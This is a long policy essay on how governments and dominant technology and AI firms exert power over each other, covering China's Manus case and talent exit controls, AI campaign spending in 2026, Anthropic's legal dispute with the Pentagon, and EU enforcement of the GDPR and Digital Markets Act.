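Money and people are also hard to move out of China. A Chinese citizen can normally change only about $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year, and companies need government approval to invest abroad. The government can also stop people from leaving. Ma was able to spend months in Tokyo in 2022, but Alibaba stayed in Hangzhou.

A foreign firm can withdraw from China more easily than a Chinese firm can. Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010, after a cyberattack that it traced to China, and sent users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. It had about a third of the Chinese search market but earned most of its revenue elsewhere. China's power over Alibaba is therefore weak evidence of how much power a host state such as Canada has over OpenAI.

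Companies with customers abroad have moved further. PDD, which owns Pinduoduo and Temu, a shopping site for customers outside China, moved its official head office to Dublin in 2023, though Pinduoduo's business remains in China. Shein, a clothing retailer that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and doesn't sell to Chinese consumers. It still buys most of its clothes from Chinese factories, and it asked Chinese regulators to approve its plans to list in New York and then London. Both plans stalled, partly because American and British politicians opposed them.

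### Manus and Meta

Manus had even less to keep it in China. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little human help, and uses other companies' models instead of training its own large one. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. An investment from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, then led to a US Treasury inquiry. In July 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore. It cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in the state-run Global Times.

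Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* explains Manus's move as a way around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Manus wanted the American government to stop regarding it as Chinese, so it wasn't fleeing Chinese regulation, at least at first.

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese state media accused Manus of shedding its Chinese identity to escape supervision, and the authorities stopped two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China while they investigated. On 27 April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the deal and ordered the companies to undo it.

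Meta complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In the end Tencent and two other earlier investors, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, paid Meta $2 billion for Manus, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge. Some users had lost data they created while Meta owned it.

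China's government had no obvious legal authority over a Singaporean company with no Chinese customers, and Singapore's government said that the deal hadn't broken its laws. But China kept the founders from leaving China until the matter was settled. It also had some influence over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, roughly 11% of its revenue. Meta hasn't said that this revenue influenced its decision, but it would have been a good reason not to fight over a $2 billion purchase.

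Manus fared better than its founders could have expected in April. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* reported that the round valued Manus at $4 billion and that the authorities had lifted the travel bans. That valuation is twice what Meta paid, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned against comparing the two. Meta bought the whole company in cash, while the new investors bought about an eighth of it.

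By then Manus was moving partly back to China. All 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it was building a product for Chinese users. Xiao has also set up a software company in Beijing that he owns outright, according to udn's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司 全資持股主營AI軟體*. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thinks the episode tied Manus more closely to Beijing. She says investors came back so quickly because regulators had objected only to the American buyer, whereas with Ant and Didi they had objected to the companies' own businesses.

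In early December, Manus still had more than 100 staff in Singapore and operated in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*. Reports that it would list in Hong Kong had died down. China stopped its sale to Meta and brought it under mainly Chinese ownership, but let it keep its headquarters abroad. The author doubts that another company in the same position would do as well.

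### Controls on people, models and listings

Several of China's measures in 2026 concerned companies leaving the country, whereas its campaign of 2020 to 2022 dealt with what they did inside it. This suggests that officials think AI companies can leave more easily than platform companies could.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and couldn't establish how many staff were affected (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried in the Straits Times). State-owned companies have long held their senior executives' passports, but such limits are unusual at private firms. Officials chose people by how important their work was to the country, not only by rank.

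National rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security". People who break the law abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the requirement to get approval for travel abroad had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese article on that report, notes speculation that the aim is to stop whole families from fleeing.

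These limits may encourage some researchers to leave China and discourage others from returning. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before their work became important enough to put them on a list. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done a very good job of bringing talent home but that "these might be one way journeys", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

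China has also moved to control the models themselves. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies can't export freely. The proposal would cover the weights and source code of some of the most capable models, such as those that were trained on sensitive data and have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as exporting it. The proposal would not cover openly published technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and the American export rules have the same gap.

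While the ministries considered comments on the draft, companies already had to register such exports in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this requirement applies even when control of a Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner. A company attempting a sale like that of Manus would have to tell the government first.

The third control is on raising money abroad. In November the securities regulator told law firms that companies registered offshore since its 2023 rules must move their legal seat to China before they can list elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China*. It had approved six Hong Kong listings by such companies in 2026, compared with 50 in 2025 on one count, or about 25 as implied by a law firm's figures in the same report.

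AI developers are adapting to the rule. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company and moving its investors into the Chinese one before a Hong Kong listing, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. StepFun, another developer, had been making the same change. But being registered in China also has risks. StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power, halted their listing plans after an anti-corruption investigation into Shanghai's Communist Party chief, who had backed the city's AI industry (Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*). Reuters, which wrote the report, found no wrongdoing by either company.

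Entrepreneurs are still going to Singapore, but more discreetly. Hindustan Times reports that some start companies with founders of different nationalities, while others arrive with little more than an idea and forgo Chinese state grants. One company there uses mostly Chinese contractors in Chengdu for its engineering, and its managers think it would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in America as in China. Interviews with people who have already left can't show how many stayed, but they do suggest that controls on established firms encourage entrepreneurs to start new ones abroad, where officials have nothing to block.

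### What other governments could copy

Several of China's instruments already exist in countries with independent courts. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law, a higher maximum than Alibaba faced, since Alibaba's fine was based on its Chinese sales. The United States can undo a foreign takeover on security grounds, as it did when it made a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr. In June 2025 it took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and that share lets the president veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A government could ask for a similar promise from a frontier AI firm that needed its approval, much as California did with OpenAI.

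China's speed is harder for other governments to copy. Within four months of the announcement that Meta was buying Manus, China ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and the companies had separated four months later. In the United States, President Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020. Courts blocked parts of his plan, Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring a sale, and the deal closed in January 2026. The EU fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and Google's appeals lasted until 2024. Alibaba and Didi accepted their fines in China without going to court.

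Courts make regulation slower but more predictable. Investors in Chinese platforms lost far more from not knowing what regulators would do next than from the fines, and a right of appeal reduces that uncertainty. But not every democratic government offers such a right in practice, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

Most democracies couldn't lawfully carry out some parts of the campaign. A legislature could ban for-profit tutoring, but in the United States the companies would sue for compensation and have months of hearings in which to lobby against the ban. Courts would also be very unlikely to let a government stop an engineer who wasn't accused of a crime from going abroad because her work was valuable. That matters for AI, because China used this power to get Manus back. A government that can't keep founders in the country can still block the sale of a start-up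 or its technology, but it has to act before the people and know-how have left.

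## The power dominant firms hold over regulators without leaving

A firm that does not intend to leave can still get a rule weakened or delayed. Officials may need its investment, technical knowledge or products, and it can lobby, sue and fund election campaigns. Political scientists have studied this influence for decades, mostly in older industries.

### How business influences government

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in market economies. Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and a government can encourage them to do more but usually can't order them to. Voters punish governments for unemployment, so officials try to keep companies happy even if no lobbyist asks them to. A firm can have this influence, known as structural power, without being able to move, because postponing a project at home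 also means fewer jobs.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) found that managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the rules they wanted on hostile takeovers while voters paid little attention, because politicians deferred to the people who understood the subject. But managers had much less influence over executive pay, which angered the public.

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen added in 2020 that platform companies also have allies in their users, who may oppose a rule that would make a service worse. When New York City proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber added a feature to its app that showed passengers the long waits it predicted under a cap, and the city dropped the plan. But the city imposed a cap in 2018, after several drivers in financial trouble killed themselves. Culpepper and Thelen argue that platforms become vulnerable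 when people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, but frontier AI firms don't seem to have tried to mobilise them against a law in this way.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should show what policy would serve the public, that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Disliking a regulator's decisions, which is often why people call it captured, doesn't meet this standard. Nor does showing that a rule suits the industry, since it may suit the public too.

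### Knowledge and staff

Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the firms that build them. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before release. The National Security Agency's testing under a June 2026 executive order is also voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's AI Office has stronger powers, because it can demand documents and test models itself.

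Outside testers can help, but they often depend on the firms for access. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. An agency that can't check a firm's claims has to accept or reject them without knowing whether they are true. It is unknown how often this has changed a rule, because a false claim that officials believed looks much like a true one.

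Governments struggle to hire people who could close the gap in expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000 a year, while OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. People also move from government to the firms. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary, now leads OpenAI's national security strategy work. Some people move the other way, such as Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, bringing expertise the government would have struggled to develop itself.

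None of these moves shows that an official did a firm a favour. The best evidence that such favours happen comes from the US patent office, where the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, especially in years when those firms were hiring. The test was possible because examiners decide thousands of similar cases. AI agencies are new and make few comparable decisions, so nobody could run the same test on them yet.

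### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of political committees dominated AI-related political spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First.

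These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the first 12 to be called. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the losing side of a single Senate race in Ohio, so this is mostly evidence about crypto. The AI industry's worst result was in South Carolina, where its committees spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a heavily Republican state.

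Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the industry's money alone is a poor explanation for his defeat. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped amid protests from OpenAI employees.

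Paying for a politician's advertisements doesn't guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Two architects of the laws the industry has fought hardest, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

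Donors probably get access more reliably than they get votes. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Offices were three to four times as likely to offer a meeting with a senior official if they knew the visitors were donors. Access is most useful for stopping a bill, and there is little evidence of who stopped a bill that never reaches a vote. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its opponents need only 41 senators.

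### Investment promises and the revolt against data centres

If Lindblom is right, American officials should be especially careful with AI firms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment in the United States will reach about $600 billion in 2026, roughly 2% of the economy. A sudden fall in that investment could cause a recession. But the largest cloud companies would find it hard to cut their spending to punish a government, because six of them have already committed to nearly $1.5 trillion of purchases and about as much again in leases.

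Promises of investment have lost some of their appeal. In 2025 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted that Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion in the state was the largest private investment in its history. The following year, while his Republican opponent campaigned to halt data centres, Shapiro signed an order imposing strict conditions on developers and criticised "predatory developers" for bullying local officials. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, a close ally of President Trump, ran advertisements attacking his opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI hub.

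Both were responding to voters. In a June poll by Echelon Insights, only 27% of voters would support a data centre in their community, fewer than would support a nuclear power plant. Voters worry about electricity bills, water and jobs. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, as NDTV Profit reported.

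The firms have since offered better terms. Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centres. Google and Meta also told the Associated Press that they would be more open with communities, according to The Straits Times. This fits Culpepper's finding, because local officials used to negotiate tax breaks with little public attention and now have to defend them at elections.

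Opposition to data centres may do less to make AI models safer. A county that rejects a data centre affects where, and perhaps when, a firm trains its next model, but not how the firm tests it. People who object to noise and higher electricity bills may have no view on safety audits. Still, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Democrats used the issue to defeat Republicans in Texas and Ohio, where many data centres are being built. Some of the winners now say they have a mandate to regulate the industry more broadly.

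### Anthropic and the Department of War

Governments also depend on AI firms as suppliers, and the American military's dispute with Anthropic tested how much power this dependence gives them. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

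That autumn the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. The limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the military was using Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

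On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

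Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no defence contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google are defence contractors that supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so the ban as announced could have shut the company down. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower and applied only to the use of Claude in contracts with the department, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its own systems within 180 days.

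Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Anyone's manipulation of how a product works, even without bad intent |
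| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Designation struck down | Ban on Claude in Pentagon work still in force |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them. Anthropic couldn't, and the government abandoned the claim. This was an information gap too, but it hurt the firm, because officials made a serious accusation without checking how the product worked. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract immediately after the ban, and that the government was still discussing work on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities.

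The appeals court was deciding a different question, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 act covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks therefore counted as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

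The government's best argument is that soldiers need to know that a tool will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may decline the military's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful uses once the military relies on its product. That argument justifies changing suppliers, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but not forbidding contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work.

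OpenAI's position also weakens the government's case. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If the contracts work as described, the Pentagon accepted limits from one supplier much like those it had punished another for requesting. The wording may differ in ways that matter, such as who decides whether a use is lawful.

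On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, warning that the ruling would discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

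The military's dependence on Claude delayed the break but didn't prevent it. The ban required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and the military used Claude in operations against Iran after talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI and xAI were ready to replace Anthropic, and the government would have been in a much weaker position with only one possible supplier.

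Anthropic didn't depend much on the Pentagon either. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a tiny share of the company's revenue. Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions in lost business, a figure no court has tested, but its share sale in November still raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Other parts of the government remain customers. Around the start of December, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

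The dispute is only a partial guide to regulation. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but a regulator can't make a firm's models safer by buying from its competitor. The case does show that a government can act harshly against a firm it relies on, and that the firm can refuse a demand and survive. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did four technology trade groups, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

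### Firms that ask for regulation

Frontier AI firms sometimes ask for rules, as Anthropic did when it proposed letting the government block unsafe models. OpenAI backed federal testing of advanced models in July 2026. In October it told Governor Newsom that it supported requiring shutdown controls and yearly independent audits, Broadband Breakfast reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that contained both requirements.

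One explanation is that the firms' leaders are worried. Their models became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, so a firm could reasonably have changed its mind about audits. A firm that is worried but fears losing customers to less careful rivals also has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions is some evidence of sincerity, because the company knew the Pentagon would punish it for refusing. But a reputation for safety also helps Anthropic sell Claude to cautious businesses.

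Another explanation is that a firm that expects a law wants to help write it. Leading the Future also supports federal regulation if it is light, and a weak federal law that overrode the states would be better for its donors than 50 strict state laws. Sacks makes a harsher version of this argument. According to Constantin, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks told them to stop seeking an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace liability for harm. He said they could just slow down.

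Sacks is right that official approval could be valuable protection against lawsuits. His suggestion that the firms simply slow down is weaker. A firm that paused alone would probably lose business to the others, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break competition law. The firms may have a sincere reason for needing an exemption from that law and still profit from it.

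The third possibility is that the firms want rules that small rivals can't afford. SB 53 is a poor example, since its heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Better examples would be a licence required of every developer, or a rule that developers must be able to shut down their models, which anyone publishing open weights would struggle to meet.

These motives can coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle noted in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, for opposite reasons. Officials can rarely establish a firm's motive, but they can check whom a proposal would exempt and which existing laws it would replace.

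### Lobbying, lawsuits and the test for capture

Lobbying by AI firms is easiest to assess when documents show what they asked for, as OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act does. Other firms, however, were lobbying for similar changes. Spending totals are much less informative. Meta spent about $24 million on US federal lobbying in 2024 and OpenAI less than $2 million, but those figures don't show which firm changed more laws.

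Lawsuits provide the clearest evidence of this power because court orders are dated and take effect immediately, as in xAI's case against Colorado. California passed a children's privacy law in 2022, but the industry group NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023 and again in 2025. Suing doesn't always work, as xAI found in Minnesota, and judges are supposed to block unconstitutional laws.

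The Colorado case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because a firm openly set out to stop a law and the law then became weaker. But the governor had doubted the original law from the start, and people who want to prevent discrimination can reasonably disagree about whether its risk programmes and yearly assessments would have prevented it. The case therefore proves influence but not capture, which is harder to show.

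The evidence that AI firms gain influence through campaign money, promises of investment and jobs for former officials is mostly correlational. A politician who takes the industry's money and votes its way may have already agreed with it, which would also explain the donation. Shapiro's reversal and Donalds's support for state rules are evidence that these channels can fail, and no AI case so far is equally strong evidence that they work.

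## What happens when firms stay and rules are enforced

A firm that has failed to stop a rule and doesn't want to leave can still break it or comply in ways that change little. European regulators have the longest record of enforcing rules against large technology firms that stayed, mostly on privacy and competition. Enforcement of AI laws has barely begun.

### When a fine deters

A fine deters a firm if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the firm gains by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. If a violation would earn a firm $100 million and it expects a one-in-four chance of punishment, the fine has to exceed $400 million. Delay raises that threshold to about $532 million if the firm pays three years later and the discount rate is 10% a year.

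The European Commission's 2025 fine on Meta was probably far too small to deter violations of the Digital Markets Act, which has restricted the largest platforms since March 2024. Meta made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. The Commission ruled that users should also have had a free version that used less of their data. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million (about $228 million) for the period from March to November 2024.

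Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, including about $38 billion from Europe, a figure that covers non-EU countries such as Britain. The fine was about 0.9% of eight months of European revenue, or roughly $25.6 billion. Even if Meta had been certain of the fine, breaking the rule would have been profitable if it raised European revenue by more than 0.9%. With a 50% chance of a fine, the threshold would have been 0.45%.

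Nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained by withholding a free alternative to personalised advertising, but a change Apple made in 2021 gives a rough guide. Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of its revenue. Meta probably gained less than 8% by withholding the alternative, because many Europeans would have accepted personalised advertising anyway, but it could easily have gained more than 0.9%.

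The Commission could have fined Meta much more, because the act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide yearly revenue, or about $16.5 billion for Meta. It also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue against a firm that ignores an order. For Meta that would have been about $22 million a day, so the total would have passed the original fine within 11 days. The daily penalties are probably the stronger deterrent, because they grow until the firm complies.

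American states have won far more money from Meta than the EU has. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion, more than 70 times the EU's 2025 fine, to settle a lawsuit by a majority of the states, which had accused it of deliberately designing addictive features for children, according to DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The two cases concerned different harms, so the comparison is weak evidence of which authority judged its case better, but a settlement of that size could matter even to a company with Meta's earnings.

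### What the GDPR changed

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The largest so far is €1.2 billion, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But the privacy group noyb calculated from official figures that only about 1.3% of the cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many cases are trivial or end in a settlement, so the chance of a fine for a serious violation is higher.

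Much of the GDPR's burden seems to have fallen on small developers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Most of the apps that left had few users. They thought the missing new apps mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which app will become popular. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run.

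The fall in new apps is hard to dismiss, but the estimate of lost value is less certain. Most apps were available in Europe, so there was no large group of unaffected apps for comparison, and the result depends heavily on timing. The model also leaves out the value of privacy, though someone who lost a torch app that collected her contacts may have been better off without it.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of venture deals for technology firms and the amount raised also fell in the EU relative to the United States after the law took effect. Their study covers the short run, when investors might have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

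The law also temporarily helped the largest firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google or Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

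Tracking fell less than the number of consent banners would suggest. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that a company serving travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the law. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time, and advertisers valued them more. A likely explanation is that people who used to avoid tracking by deleting cookies could now refuse it outright, leaving those who had never avoided it. Tracking in phone apps changed even less. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues examined nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little difference in how many contained other companies' tracking software.

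So most firms complied with the visible part of the GDPR, and some people who didn't want to be tracked escaped it, but the main business of collecting data continued. Whether the gain in privacy was worth the loss of apps depends on how much Europeans value it, which none of these studies measured.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act has changed products that people in the EU use, though slowly. From March 2024, Apple had to show European iPhone users a list of browsers to choose from, and Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France, from a small base. Meta promised Facebook and Instagram users a new choice from January 2026, between fully personalised advertising and a free version that uses less personal data.

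*Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, observes that each time Apple adjusted its rules, it added terms that helped it keep its market position. In January 2024 Apple agreed to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU, but introduced a fee of 50 cents for each first yearly installation beyond a million. A developer with three million installations would have owed €1 million a year even if it had sold very little. MacPaw closed its rival store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

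In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Avcioglu (2026), in *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute*, reports that the Commission said developers should be able to tell customers about such offers free of charge. Sixteen months after the fine, Apple announced new terms, which took effect on 1 October 2026.

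| Where the customer gets the app and pays | Apple's standard commission |
|---|---|
| App Store, with Apple's payment system | 26% |
| App Store, with another payment system inside the app | 20% |
| App Store, then a link to the developer's website | 15% |
| Another app store or the web | 5% |

Apple (2026) charges small developers less and no longer charges a fee per installation. The developer with three million installations would now owe €1 million only if it distributed its app outside the App Store and sold €20 million of digital goods.

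Sending customers to a website still saves a developer little. On a €10 purchase Apple takes €1.50 instead of €2.60, and the developer has to pay for card processing out of the €1.10 difference. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and runs a rival app store, called the charges "junk fees" and said the law would lose its meaning if the Commission accepted them, according to Astera's *ЕС одобрил изменения App Store, Epic Games назвала новые сборы Apple «мусорными»*. A free link is of little use if each sale through it costs 15%, so it seems a weak defense for Apple to say that it charges for the sale and not for the information.

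Xinhua reported that the Commission nonetheless welcomed the terms and promised to monitor them. The head of Aptoide, another rival store, also welcomed the end of the per-installation fee. Smaller stores may therefore gain from the settlement even though Apple kept most of its charges.

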